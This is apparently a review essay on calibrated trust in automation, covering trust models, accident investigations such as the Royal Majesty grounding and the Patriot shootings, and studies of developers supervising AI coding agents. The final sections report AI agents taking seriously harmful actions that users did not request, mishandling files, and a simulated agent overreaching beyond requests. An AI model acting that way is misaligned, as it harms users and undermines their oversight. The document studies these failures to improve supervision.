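Suppose trust equals a/(a + b), where a starts at 4 and b at 1. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. Trust starts at 4/5, or 0.80, and rises to 9/10, or 0.90, after five successes. One failure then lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69, and it takes 27 more successes to return to 0.90 (36/40).

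The extra weight on failures explains only part of this slow recovery. Even if a failure added just 1 to b, trust would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 and take nine successes to recover. An operator who expects a machine to succeed learns much more from a failure than from a success. With equal weights, a failure lowers trust a/b times as much as a success raises it, which is nine times as much when trust is 0.90. Trust that builds slowly and falls quickly is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias.

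If operators give successes and failures equal weight, their trust gradually approaches the machine's true reliability. If they count failures three times as much as successes, their trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. More experience would never correct this undertrust.

The Beta equation gives the same final trust whatever the order of successes and failures, so it cannot explain first impressions on its own, but it can when combined with the feedback loop. If the operator in the illustration has a self-confidence of 0.75, the early failure lowers trust to 0.69 and the operator switches to manual control. If the operator then sees nothing of the machine's performance while it is off, a and b stop changing and trust stays at 0.69. Had the failure come after 30 successes, trust would have fallen only from 0.97 to 0.89, and the operator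 would have kept using the machine.

Another approach uses a general model of memory, with no special mechanism for trust. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) assume that operators judge a system by recalling similar experiences. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall. Each occurrence of an experience adds t^(−d) to the strength of the memory, where t is the time since it happened and d is the rate of forgetting. If d is 0.5, an event one trial ago adds 1 and an event 25 trials ago adds 0.2.

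Lebiere and colleagues compared their model with people who searched aerial images for a target. For each image, participants chose between an instant automated cue that was right 70% of the time and a human commander's cue that was always right but took five seconds. The model's internal estimate of the automation's reliability was similar to participants' ratings.

### Do the models match what people do?

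Yang and colleagues tested how single successes and failures change trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then gave them 40 trials. In each trial, participants saw two images, one of which they had seen before, and chose one. They then saw a recommendation from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

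Right recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so failures had about three times the effect of successes. But average trust at the end was about 70 out of 100, and at that level the Beta model predicts that a failure will have 2.3 times the effect of a success (70/30) even when it weights them equally. Most of the asymmetry could therefore come from ordinary learning about a machine that is usually right.

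Trust at the end of the experiment is more informative. The table compares it with values calculated from the Beta equation. Each calculation starts from a = 4 and b = 1 and adds 1 to a for each success, but the calculations differ in how much weight they give failures.

| Aid's reliability | Average trust after 40 trials | Equation, failures add 1 | Equation, failures add 2 | Equation, failures add 3 |
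|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 71 | 56 | 46 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 80 | 68 | 59 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 89 | 82 | 75 |

Giving failures a weight of 2 predicts the average trust rating to within a point for the 70% and 90% aids, but the prediction is 6 points too low for the 80% aid. This suggests that people did give failures extra weight, though less than the threefold weight in the illustration. The comparison is rough, because it treats a trust rating as a percentage and the weight was chosen after seeing the results. Individual ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 26 points for the 70% aid.

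Trust also depended on things the equation leaves out. When a participant's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right, so participants partly forgave errors that did no harm. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it helped correct a wrong first choice and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, whereas Lee and Moray had found that they were independent.

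An aid whose reliability changes is harder to judge. In the first experiment of *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), participants did the colour task that Holland and colleagues later reused. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

If reliability changes in six equal steps over the 300 trials, both groups see 225 successes and 75 failures. With failures adding 2 to b, the Beta equation gives both groups the same final trust of 0.60. It predicts that trust in the declining aid will rise to 0.98 after the first 50 trials and then fall, while trust in the improving aid will drop to 0.36 and then climb. But trust fell in both groups, and the equation does not explain the fall among people whose aid was improving.

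One possible reason is that participants did not learn whether the aid was right. They could compare its advice with their own opinion, but they could learn little from this if their own accuracy was poor. When an aid's reliability rises from 50% to 100%, its agreement with someone who is right 70% of the time rises only from 50% to 70%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. If confident participants were also more accurate, this may explain why reliability had more influence on trust when self-confidence was higher.

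A lack of feedback probably does not fully explain why trust fails to follow later changes in reliability. Participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) received immediate feedback, and their trust still did not follow these changes. The system's initial reliability also seems to matter. In Rittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, trust rose as the aid improved from 70% to 100% reliability. They advise that people start using a system only once it is reliable enough. The decline in their first experiment may depend on the procedure, since Holland and colleagues, who asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, did not find it.

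The models also assume that one pattern fits everyone. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, with 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in their trust in 5-point steps. The researchers fitted equations to one session and tested them on another.

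Looking back two steps instead of one made little difference to the predictions for any participant, which supports Lee and Moray's choice of a first-order model. But people differed in how they responded to good and bad performance. Williams and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

- 59.2% were "ambivalent", with trust that persisted about equally in good and bad periods.
- 32.6% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
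- About 8% were "optimistic", quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These labels are only approximate. In the ambivalent group, the fitted response to below-average performance was 2.7 times as strong as the response to above-average performance, so most of these people were not neutral either. In the pessimistic group, the fitted coefficients for performance were negative, which would mean that trust fell when the robots found survivors faster. This suggests that the equation did not describe the group well. The optimistic group had only about four members.

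Knowing a person's type in advance would help predict how a failure will affect them. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used a decision tree based on personal characteristics to identify people's type with 70% accuracy. The aim was to find people whose trust may not follow the Bayesian pattern. The Beta equation could forecast their trust incorrectly, however much evidence they have seen.

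## What has miscalibrated trust done in ships, weapons, vehicles and robots?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants who misjudged a machine lost a few points. Similar misjudgements at sea, in war and on the road have contributed to wrecks and deaths. Official investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents almost minute by minute.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) states that the GPS antenna cable began to come loose 52 minutes into the voyage, and that the receiver permanently lost the satellite signal within another 20 minutes. The receiver then switched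 to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and so misses any sideways drift.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, and from then on its small screen showed SOL and DR. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software could not detect the mark and kept using the positions. The remaining safeguard was an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed, and the alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted west.

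The three watch officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but all testified that they did not see the letters on this voyage. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied it from the GPS, so the plot could not reveal a GPS error. A separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two of the officers said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

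Other signs appeared on the last evening. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at the expected time and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, though it probably marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy, but told the master he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the lanes, and then blue and white water ahead. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

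According to the ship's log, the signal had been missing for about 33 hours when the ship ran aground. The NTSB wrote that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, which is the length of the voyage up to the grounding.

NTSB investigators named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause, together with poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The officers' trust had low temporal specificity, meaning that it reflected about three years of accurate positions and did not change when the receiver's state changed. They had also learned to wait for the alarm, because earlier GPS trouble had usually set it off, so silence seemed to mean that the data were good.

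### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Patriot classified targets partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the jet's descent matched the system's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew and did not reply. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired,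 killing both men in the Tornado. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board also listed other factors besides trust. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

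In April, Patriot units shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a military investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootings, describes the events in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and the missile's own seeker found the F/A-18.

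The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Lower trust in Patriot's decisions would not have corrected that mistake, and the standby order was already a sign of reduced trust.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, of which two (18%) were friendly aircraft. That was about one attack for every 20,000 coalition sorties. A crew could rightly believe that Patriot hardly ever led to an attack on a friendly aircraft and still trust a warning too much, because genuine targets were so rare.

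The crews had little chance to learn this. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but that information never reached operator training, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

### A hands-free Ford, 2024

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The Ford was using BlueCruise in hands-free mode, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The NTSB published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

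Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected as moving. Ford designed it this way because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and needless braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road but does not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on but did not identify the Honda as a hazard.

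An attentive driver could have seen the Honda about 12 seconds before impact, and the driver of another car had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. A camera tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert after the driver looks away for five seconds. At the speed the Ford was going, a car covers about 550 feet in that time. The system gave alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second count. The monitoring system still rated the driver as attentive in the last five seconds, when the driver looked ahead only briefly. The NTSB gives the total time looking ahead in those five seconds as at most 0.4 seconds in one place and about 1 second in another.

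The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It inferred overreliance from the driver's pattern of glances, the earlier alerts and signs that he understood the system's limits. He had owned the car since it was new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, so inexperience was an unlikely explanation. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and declined an NTSB interview.

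The same NTSB report covers a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, which killed two people. The Ford was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and its driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The NTSB again cited overreliance, but the crash is weaker evidence about trust because it had so many other causes.

### How much of this was trust?

Nobody measured the operators' trust before any of these accidents. Investigators inferred it from the operators' reliance on the systems, and each act has other possible explanations. The Royal Majesty's officers may have overlooked two abbreviations on a small screen because nothing drew their eyes to them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and acted within their rules of engagement. Navigation screens distract drivers even in cars with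 no automation, and some researchers think the problem is often attention rather than trust.

Accident files also leave out the voyages and drives that ended safely. Without records of those, nobody can tell whether operators who crash trust their machines more than operators who don't. Knowing the outcome can also distort judgement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crew may never have known that they were shooting at an aircraft.

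### Experiments on relying too much

In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh held the display and workload constant and changed only the machine's behaviour. The NTSB cited this study when it explained the Royal Majesty grounding. In the first experiment, 24 people worked at a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

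The automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and alternated between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it changed. Both groups had the same tasks and gauges, so workload and display cannot explain the difference. Workload still mattered, since people with no other tasks missed few failures.

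The constant groups resemble the Royal Majesty's officers, who also had other duties and a machine that behaved the same way day after day. But the experiment recorded only which failures people caught, not what they thought of the automation or where they looked. It also set no standard for how often people should have checked the gauges.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would rely on a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. It went straight there for half of them, but took a wrong turn and wandered first for the other half. While the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot stood in the corridor, pointing towards an unfamiliar doorway at the back of the building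 instead of the marked exit the participant had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it lose its way. In a small follow-up, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot, and only two left the way they had come in.

In the same group's previous experiments, which simulated emergencies on a screen, people relied on a robot less after it made a mistake. People in real smoke may have followed the robot anyway because they had no time to think about its mistake. Or they may have assumed that nobody would install an emergency robot that did not know the way out, and so trusted its purpose despite its performance. Only the second explanation is about trust. The back doorway was also a possible way out, so following the robot there was less reckless than entering the dark room.

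Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on decisions closer to those of the Patriot crews. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, could then receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

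People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it too readily. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Confidence in the adviser and the difficulty of the task also affected how often people switched. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not teach anyone about AI, so the results do not show that a short course would make a sceptic too trusting. Participants also did not have a soldier's training, time pressure or responsibility for a death. The study does suggest that some users can trust a system too much while others trust the same system too little.

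### Trusting too little

Lee and See cite paper mills that Zuboff studied in the 1980s as an example of disuse. Some operators there rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Computer control had cut the operators off from the sounds and smells of the process, as it had the boiler operator. Zuboff's interviews and observations explain their reluctance but do not measure the lost production. Some operators may have been right to distrust a controller that did not yet work well.

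False alarms are a better-documented cause of undertrust. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their responses to the alarm's reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were genuine. This can be disastrous, even though it looks like good calibration. If 25 of 100 alarms are genuine, a person who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will respond to only about 6 of the genuine ones. When answering takes a minute and a missed emergency kills people, the right policy is to answer every alarm.

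Managers also react to false alarms, sometimes by silencing the system for everyone. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. Air traffic control had a system that warned of aircraft flying too low, but the US aviation authority had restricted it because it gave many false warnings, so it could not give one on that approach. The NTSB listed the crew's conduct of the approach first among the causes and the restricted system as a contributing factor.

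The Royal Majesty, whose officers trusted one instrument too much, also had a silenced alarm. Its depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but the crew set it to zero in port to stop it sounding continuously, and nobody had set it back. The NTSB concluded that at the usual setting it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

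Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at US air traffic control centres. Just under half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore warnings. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens, often before the warning sounds, so they can judge each warning for themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less information to judge by.

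Undertrust leaves fewer records than overtrust partly because investigators start from accidents. They consider the machine's role from the start when it fails and its operator does not step in, but if the operator has switched off a machine that would have helped, the accident looks like ordinary human error. The machine has usually recorded nothing about what it would have done. Many of the losses from undertrust are also too small to investigate. When the drone operator overrules the aid by day, no record links the extra mistakes to undertrust.

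After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's approval. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to work, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot had by then engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Whether the Air Force trusted the system too little depends on how it weighed the risk of shooting down more friendly aircraft against the risk of letting missiles through. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the units defended, so the decision was never tested and no loss resulted.

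## Do people who supervise AI agents trust them too much?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Companies that run agents can compare failures with ordinary use because their software logs routine approvals and interruptions as well as failures, whereas accident investigators can rarely compare a crash with the trips that ended safely. Most research on how people supervise agents comes from software development, which adopted them early.

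Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program. The agent proposes a plan, edits files, runs tests and hands over the code. The developer can approve each step when the agent asks permission, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the finished code. A permission prompt lets the developer stop a deletion before it happens, whereas an interruption may come too late. Checking the finished code may not reveal that the agent read a file of passwords.

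### One dangerous command per session

The largest test of step-by-step approval appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Approving the command had no effect.

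Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

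A 97% approval rate does not by itself show overtrust, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of all commands. The experiment is more informative because it measured how people respond to dangerous commands. Late in a session, testers rejected these about 5% of the time, hardly more than the 3% of all prompts that users reject in ordinary work. The two figures come from different people, but they suggest that by then testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

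The testers may still have had good reason to pay little attention, because they were not working on their own projects. If reading a command takes 5 seconds and reveals any danger, and repairing the damage from a dangerous command takes a developer 5 hours, then reading saves the developer time when more than one command in 3,600 is dangerous. It would not save time for a tester who has no files to lose.

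The drop from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. In the Beta equation described earlier, an operator who starts with a = 4 and b = 1 expects one command in five to be bad. After 50 good ones, the operator expects one in 55. A well-calibrated person would therefore check somewhat less over time. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

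Anthropic published the study to support making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) found the result on human approval convincing but wanted independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

There is also some evidence from real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the approval failed to prevent a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This rate can't be applied to ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones.

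### When the prompt says too little

People may also approve harmful actions because they cannot tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A harmless-looking upload may be dangerous because of a file the agent copied three steps earlier.

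Telling such people to trust the agent less might lead them to reject more commands, but without the missing information they would still be guessing. This explanation does not fit Anthropic's experiment, however, because the danger there was visible in the prompt.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. An agent that stops asking after ten approvals may be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

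One possible remedy is to let people decide in advance, when they are not busy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who had no professional software background. Some wrote plain-language rules about which consequences they would accept, and a simulated agent then tried to do things beyond their requests. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, the rules blocked less of this overreach than case-by-case review by a person or a program. Participants approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

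### Better supervision or growing complacency?

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. They also interrupted about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

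Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, supervision becomes more selective, and trust rises because users have learned what the agent can do.

The same numbers could also reflect growing complacency. Users may get tired of prompts, switch them off and notice only the most obvious problems. The rise in interruptions does not rule out complacency, because an agent that runs unchecked for longer gives its user more to interrupt. Interruptions are also not always corrections. In Anthropic's data, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from people who already had the help they needed.

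A third possibility is that users changed their settings without coming to trust the agent much more. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the default to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike an agent may also quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users more trusting on average.

To tell better supervision from complacency, researchers would need to know which turns went wrong. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 turns, and an experienced user interrupts 90. The interruption rate is 9% whether the user catches 45 of the mistakes (90%) or only 5 (10%). As users approve fewer steps, the share of mistakes they stop should hold steady or rise if they are supervising better, and fall if they are becoming complacent. Researchers would also need to record whether each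 interruption came in time, since stopping an agent does not restore a database it has already deleted.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that people can delegate more without supervising badly. In about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. When a model rated users as expert in the task, each of their prompts led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. But the model based its ratings partly on signs of supervision, such as what users asked the agent to verify and who corrected whom, and a successful session can still contain a harmful action that nobody noticed. The ratings also measured expertise in the task, which is different from experience with the agent.

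By contrast, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no sign that those who give agents more autonomy compensate by checking actions more closely or using more safeguards. The survey examined 77 pairings of a development activity with a type of action. In 48 of them, developers who gave agents more autonomy in the activity also more often approved that type of action without close review.

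Careful review of code did not protect against careless approval of actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is not explained simply by heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more actions. These figures are all self-reported.

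Logs of code review show a similar change over time. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which someone has to review before it goes in. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

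Yu and colleagues consider habituation, a weakening response to something familiar, more likely than calibration alone. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had risen for good reason would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This is doubtful, because a more reliable agent warrants fewer checks when the stakes stay the same. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads good code carefully may write nothing. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that if the agents improved, rising approval would be rational. Counting the defects later found in approved code would help show which explanation is right.

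### Confident reviewers, missed defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the researchers planted a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, they planted a silent defect, so the code was wrong but passed the tests. They told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

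Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Their confidence that the solution met every requirement hardly varied with the outcome. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Of the 43 solutions that still contained the defect, 34 received a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Detection rates varied much more than confidence, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

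Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
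| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from this evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They missed more defects by checking the wrong thing than at any other step. They also rated their confidence in the finished solution, so high ratings may reflect too much faith in their own checks as well as too much trust in the agent. Someone who trusted the agent less but reran the same example three times would still miss the refunds. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

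Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent checking was less than 5 minutes.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. After all participants saw how their first-round solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence stayed about the same. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

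The experiment used small tasks with little at stake, and one participant said this was why they had not put in more effort. The researchers also chose the defects, so the 39% is not an estimate of what developers catch at work.

### Developers' rules of thumb

Developers at work cannot read everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. They relied on four rules of thumb when reviewing:

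- If the plan is good, the agent has probably followed it.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's summary will reveal any serious problem.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in areas one does not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and complex to inspect fully. Each saves time, and the first three can be sound if someone has tested them. A developer who has compared 50 plans with the resulting code knows how reliably a good plan leads to good code. Without such a comparison, the developer is only shifting trust from the code to the plan.

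The rule about plans may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands. They may be focusing on the choices they understand best. But a sensible plan to tidy up a project can still include a command that deletes the wrong folder. *Looks Fine to Me* showed that the rule about tests fails when defects are silent.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is harder to justify, because a developer's ignorance of a programming language does not make the agent better at it. Low self-confidence may explain why people do it anyway, as in Lee and Moray's plant experiments. A developer who would do worse alone may be right to use the agent, but not knowing the language is a reason to ask someone who does before accepting the agent's work.

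### Reviewers who report distrust

Reviewers of AI-written code say they are wary of it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI systems. Of these, 64.9% trusted the AI's work less than a person's before inspecting the code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If they could not resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would typically block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

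These answers seem to conflict with the rising approvals in Yu and colleagues' logs. But the two studies covered different people, and a reviewer who starts with low trust can still approve code that looks good. Reviewers may also describe what they believe they should do rather than what they actually do. Lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether the AI-written changes contained more defects, so some of the extra blocking may be disuse, with reviewers rejecting good code.

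### Students' trust in five everyday tasks

People may trust an agent more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
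|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust thus varied somewhat by task. The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. They could verify its answer before submitting anything, but they couldn't take back the email once it was sent.

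All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when the agent does the job competently but the user wishes it had asked first. One student had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to pause.

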